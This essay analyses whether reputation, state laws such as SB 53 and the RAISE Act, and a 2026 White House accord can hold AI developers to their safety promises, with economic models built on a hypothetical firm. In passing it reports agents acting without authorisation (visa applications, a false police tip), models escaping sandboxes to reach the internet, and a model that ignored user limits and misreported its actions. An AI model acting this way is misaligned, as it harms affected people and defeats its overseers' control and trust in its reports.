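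The White House responded more forcefully to a safety failure in October. Anthropic had disclosed, months after the events, that one of its agents had filled in US visa applications and sent a false tip to police. The White House then ordered leading developers to disclose such incidents immediately and help anyone affected. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) called this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. The White House was responding to the unauthorised behaviour and late disclosure, regardless of whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

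In June, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone to comply, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. Mint does not report that a broken promise prompted the decision. The episode shows how much officials can damage a developer's business without cancelling a government contract. Developers therefore have reason to stay on good terms with officials, but that may mean pleasing them rather than keeping promises to the public.

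### When a promise becomes a legal duty

US consumer law covers some false promises. The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A false claim about data security would probably qualify, because customers want their records to stay private. It would be harder to show that a false promise to pause development affected anyone's choice of chatbot. The law therefore works best for promises that affect customers' choices, which are also the ones reputation already protects best.

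The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates that order. A developer that sincerely makes a promise and later withdraws it openly may not have deceived anyone.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million when large developers violate their own safety frameworks. Developers must also publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

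The Midas Project tested these duties early on when it alleged that OpenAI had breached its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this. Before SB 53, the two sides could have argued indefinitely about the framework's ambiguous wording. Now the state's Attorney General can ask a court to decide what that wording meant. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and any ambiguity in it makes a violation harder to prove.

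No penalty under SB 53 has become public. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, including one on unfair business practices that allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Courts have discretion over how many violations to count and how much to fine for each, so the actual penalty could be far smaller.

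New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, which could reveal breaches that a developer's own reports leave out.

### Can the law give reputation better evidence?

Fines of this size cannot replace reputation. Northgate would pay $1 million, or even $3 million, to earn an extra $1.5 billion by releasing a model early. The information that these laws produce could have a much larger effect. If mandatory reports raised the chance that outsiders noticed Northgate's breach from 50 to 80 per cent, reputation could deter a breach worth up to $3.6 billion to the company, rather than $2.25 billion. That increase is 1,350 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

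An official finding could also persuade people who would ignore a campaign group. A court can compel testimony and hear the company's defence, so it is less likely to blame a company wrongly. A hospital that would not cancel a contract over a watchdog's blog post might cancel it if a court ruled that the supplier had lied.

However, some of the information doesn't reach the people who could act on it. California exempts reports of safety incidents from public records requests, and its yearly summaries must not identify the companies involved. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could help criminals repeat an attack. But customers can't leave a developer over an incident if they don't know which developer was involved.

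Better information also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, which leaves the legal fine as the only penalty for a breach. Laws like SB 53 can only strengthen a reaction that customers or investors already have.

### Will companies promise less?

SB 53 penalises a company for violating a framework that it writes itself, which gives the company a reason to word its promises cautiously. Northgate could be liable for giving testers nine days after promising them 30. If its framework promised testing only "where time allows", giving them nine days would probably be lawful.

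Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory that legal duties encourage weaker promises, but it is not strong evidence, because Anthropic gave several other reasons for the change. Even without a new law, a company would have reason to weaken an expensive commitment.

SB 53 limits the problem in two ways. Large developers must have a framework that covers subjects including how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their model weights, so they cannot avoid the law by promising nothing. They must also publish and justify material changes to the framework, which makes it easier to see when they weaken it. But neither rule sets a minimum standard of safety, so a company can comply with a vague framework or openly replace a strict one with a looser one.

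Lawmakers could avoid this by penalising harm instead. Kahn reports growing interest in strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes even if it was careful. In many places, the owner of a tiger is liable in this way for any injury it causes. Northgate could not then reduce its liability by promising less, but it would still have no particular reason to keep a promise unless doing so made accidents less likely. Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage open-source AI.

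### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary promises. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

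Outsiders can easily check whether a company has appointed an auditor or formed a committee, but unless the findings become public, they will struggle to tell whether the auditor saw the right evidence or whether the controls worked. A company could therefore keep the promises outsiders can check while its other safeguards remained poor.

One audience for the accord, the White House, does have the power to punish developers. Kahn writes that the administration's earlier requests were formally voluntary but strongly implied that companies that refused would face restrictions on releasing their products. A few months' delay to its best model could cost a developer far more than a fine under SB 53. If the White House made the same threat over the accord and carried it out after a breach, developers would have a strong reason to comply.

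The same officials would decide what counted as a breach and whether to respond, with no published standard or schedule of penalties. In February the government tried to force Anthropic to abandon two of its own limits. A developer that signed the accord has to consider which promises the White House wants kept, and whether the White House will still want them kept when they delay a model the military is waiting for.

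## Do AI developers have enough future business at stake?

Customers, investors and governments can threaten a developer only with the loss of business it still expects to have. If a developer doubts it has much of a future, the threat is weak even when everybody would notice a breach and react to it. Northgate's future profits were worth $90 billion because it earned $10 billion a year, had a discount factor of 0.9 and expected its profits to continue unchanged forever, which is something no real AI developer expects.

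### Growth and survival

Suppose Northgate's profit grows by a fraction g each year, and each year there is a chance h that the market in which it earns that profit comes to an end. Its future profits are then worth:

πx/(1 − x), where x = δ(1 + g)(1 − h)

The formula breaks down if x reaches 1. If there were no risk of the market ending, that would take growth of about 11 per cent a year for ever, which no firm can sustain.

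The market could end because Northgate fails, or because a rival builds such good models that nobody wants Northgate's. Northgate might also win so decisively that its customers have no alternative. It would then keep its profits but no longer have to fear losing customers, so concern for its reputation would no longer hold it to its promises, just as if it had failed.

As before, Northgate has an even chance of being caught and would then lose 5 per cent of its business:

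| Northgate's prospects | Value today of future profits at stake | Largest gain that reputation can deter |
|---|---|---|
| Level profits, no risk of the market ending | $90 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Profits grow by 5% a year | $172 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Level profits, 30% chance each year that the market ends | $17 billion | $0.43 billion |
| Profits double every year for three years, then stay level | $634 billion | $15.8 billion |
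| The same rapid growth, with the 30% chance | $83 billion | $2.1 billion |

A market with a 30 per cent chance of ending each year lasts a little over three years on average. That risk cuts the limit by about four-fifths, and even an eightfold rise in profits doesn't quite restore it.

Slow detection also does more damage in such a market. When Northgate's market was safe, a two-year delay in noticing the breach lowered the limit by a fifth. With the 30 per cent risk, the same delay lowers it by three-fifths, to $0.17 billion, because the contest may be over before customers learn they have a reason to leave.

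### When the temptation peaks

The gain from breaking a promise also changes from year to year. Cabral shows why this matters using the example of a borrower who needs a dollar each year to invest. If she repays the loan, she keeps the profit left after interest. If she runs off with the dollar, nobody lends to her again.

Suppose she makes 20 cents every year. Repaying is worth 0.2/(1 − δ) to her and running off is worth 1, so she repays if her discount factor is at least 0.8. Now suppose she makes 40 cents in good years and nothing in bad ones. The two are equally likely, and she knows which kind of year it is before she decides. Her average profit is still 20 cents, but in a bad year she earns nothing by repaying except the chance to borrow again. She therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.83. In general, if her profit averages m and swings by s in either direction, the minimum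 rises from 1 − m to:

(1 − m + s)/(1 + s)

A borrower with a discount factor of 0.82 would always repay if every year were average, but would default on a full one-dollar loan in a bad year. Cabral's solution is to lend her less when she is most tempted to default. With these numbers, she would still repay a loan of about 91 cents in a bad year.

Northgate might gain $0.5 billion from skipping its outside testing in each of four years, and $6 billion in the fifth, when a new generation of models goes on sale. The average gain is $1.6 billion a year, which is below the $2.25 billion limit. But Northgate keeps its promise for only the first four years and breaks it in the fifth, because that year's gain is above the limit.

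Customers learn almost nothing from those four years. A careless developer would have kept the promise too, because breaking it wasn't worth the risk. A customer who began 80 per cent confident that Northgate was careful should still be 80 per cent confident after the fourth year. Like the lender, customers could rely on Northgate less when the stakes are high, for example by refusing to buy a major new model until the outside testers confirm that they had their 30 days.

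### Why developers might be patient

AI developers have a great deal of future business to protect. According to Moran, Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for the third quarter, which works out at about $7 billion of profit a year. The public share sale valued the company at roughly 200 times that, so nearly all of Anthropic's value lies in profits it has yet to earn.

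The company has also made plans that depend on having customers well into the 2030s. Mowshowitz's review quotes a figure of about $450 billion for the company's cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel.

These contracts could make Anthropic's promises more credible. A contract that a developer can't cancel may work like the unsellable assets in Klein and Leffler's argument, which give a firm more to lose if buyers leave. Suppose Northgate makes its $10 billion a year after paying $20 billion for computing power. If it could cancel the computing contract, losing all its customers would cost it $10 billion a year. If it couldn't, and could resell the unused capacity for only $12 billion, it would lose another $8 billion a year. Its quasi-rents would then be $18 billion a year, and reputation could deter breaches worth up to about $4 billion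 for as long as such contracts remained in force.

If other companies would pay the full $20 billion for the computing power, however, the contract would add nothing to what Northgate stands to lose. Long contracts therefore do the least to hold a developer to its promises when computing power is scarce. A developer also can't recover the money it spends on training a model, but the model loses much of its value once rivals release better ones.

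Founder control can also encourage patience. Anthropic's other shareholders cannot remove the founders for giving up some of this year's profit. Mowshowitz expects the founders' special share to lapse eventually, but only well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. So the people who made the company's promises will probably still be in charge when those promises become expensive to keep.

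A stock-market listing lets owners who plan to sell next year benefit from profits expected in ten years, because buyers will pay for those profits in the share price. That gives even short-term shareholders some reason to protect the company's reputation. But they may believe the company will have no profits in ten years unless it stays ahead now. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes investor pressure to release the models that AI companies need to keep pace.

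### Why they might not be

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it mostly cited competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. This argument is about public safety, but it also applies to profit, since a developer that falls far enough behind loses customers and influence.

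Anthropic also believes that AI may soon take over much of the work of building better AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that an AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress, and that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* reports that Anthropic has since said it meets the threshold.

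As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes AI self-improvement the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If a small lead in self-improving AI quickly grows into a large one, the next few years could decide which developers have any customers afterwards. A company that believes this would estimate h, the yearly chance that the present market ends, to be much higher than its ten-year contracts suggest.

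Computing contracts might make a struggling developer less patient. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would be about $80 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Its third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a full year, was $67 billion. The company has to keep growing to pay its bills, so a delay that sent customers to a rival could threaten its survival. Shareholders of a company close to bankruptcy also have little left to lose, so they may prefer to gamble on an early release.

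### When keeping a promise endangers the future

The condition for deterrence assumes that only a breach can cost Northgate future business. But if Northgate delays a model to finish its outside tests, a rival may overtake it for good. Let k be the share of its future business that Northgate expects to lose by keeping the promise, and F the value today of all that business. Reputation then deters a breach only if:

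gain from breach ≤ (dθ − k) × F

With a detection chance d of one half and a loss θ of 5 per cent, Northgate expects to lose 2.5 per cent of its future business if it breaks the promise. If keeping the promise carries a chance k of 1 per cent that Northgate falls hopelessly behind, the limit falls from $2.25 billion to $1.35 billion. Northgate still has a reason to keep its word, and that reason gets stronger as its future business, F, grows.

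If the chance of falling behind is 3 per cent, Northgate can expect to lose more future business by keeping the promise than by breaking it. It would break the promise even if doing so earned it nothing extra that year, because it would still expect to gain $0.45 billion. If growth then raised the value of its future business from $90 billion to $172 billion, that gain would rise to $0.86 billion. A more patient company, or one with better prospects, would have a stronger incentive to break its promise.

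The size of k depends on what rivals do. If they all had to wait too, Northgate would lose almost nothing by waiting. Dario Amodei has recommended that every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and has asked Congress for a law that would slow the whole industry. Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may lengthen. In September he argued that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. In November he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

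Anthropic's history suggests that developers may overestimate k. Amodei has said that he held back a powerful model in the summer of 2022 because of its risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic lost the early consumer market, but four years later it became the first of the leading model developers to list on the stock market (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

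Self-improving AI could make the next delay far more damaging than that one, but nobody can yet show whether it will. A company that wants to abandon a promise can therefore claim that waiting would make it lose the race, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

Developers accepted some costly delays in 2026. If they did so because they feared for their reputations, they must have thought they had enough future business to protect. But each delay has other possible explanations.

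Security is the simplest explanation for OpenAI's two pauses in training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

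OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

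OpenAI needed to fix these problems whatever it had promised. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. Further escapes could also have led to new legal restrictions. OpenAI probably worried about its reputation too, after months of publicity about the Hugging Face attack, but that would have been one more reason to make the same fixes.

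Concern for product quality could explain why OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The model did not reliably stay within the limits users set or report accurately on what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. These faults would directly harm a business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them before release. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

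Anthropic's longest delay is harder to explain by product quality. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), which covers Amodei's defence of the company's safety record, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic may have waited partly because it feared legal trouble if criminals misused the model, or because it was concerned for the public or its own reputation. But a company with a lead of several months can wait without falling behind, so k was low. The delay fits Anthropic's revised policy of considering a pause only if it has a significant lead.

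On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, beyond the dozens it had already moved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays "costly" and said that no incident had prompted the postponement.

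Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Much of the remaining work will protect model weights from theft, which investors would want even if they didn't care about public safety. Reputation may also have mattered, because only 11 days earlier Amodei had promised to pace the company's training for as long as safety required. But that promise cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic was already doing part of what Amodei promised. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus.

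Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins. It still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in its revenue, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, Reuters reports. But MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the news.

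As a rough guide, a company like Northgate would give up at most $0.3 billion if it lost all its profit for 11 days, and $1.15 billion if it lost six weeks' worth. In a stable market, reputation could justify either loss, since it could justify giving up as much as $2.25 billion. If the market had a 30 per cent chance of ending each year, reputation could justify only the 11-day loss. A real delay might cost less than these amounts, because existing models continue to sell, or far more if a rival gains a permanent lead.

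These delays reveal little about what a developer would do if keeping a promise meant falling behind. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei still considers a full halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely.

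Anthropic may soon find it harder to keep waiting. It says it will extend the postponement if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance. If rivals pull ahead over the winter, each further week of waiting will harm Anthropic more than each of the first six did.
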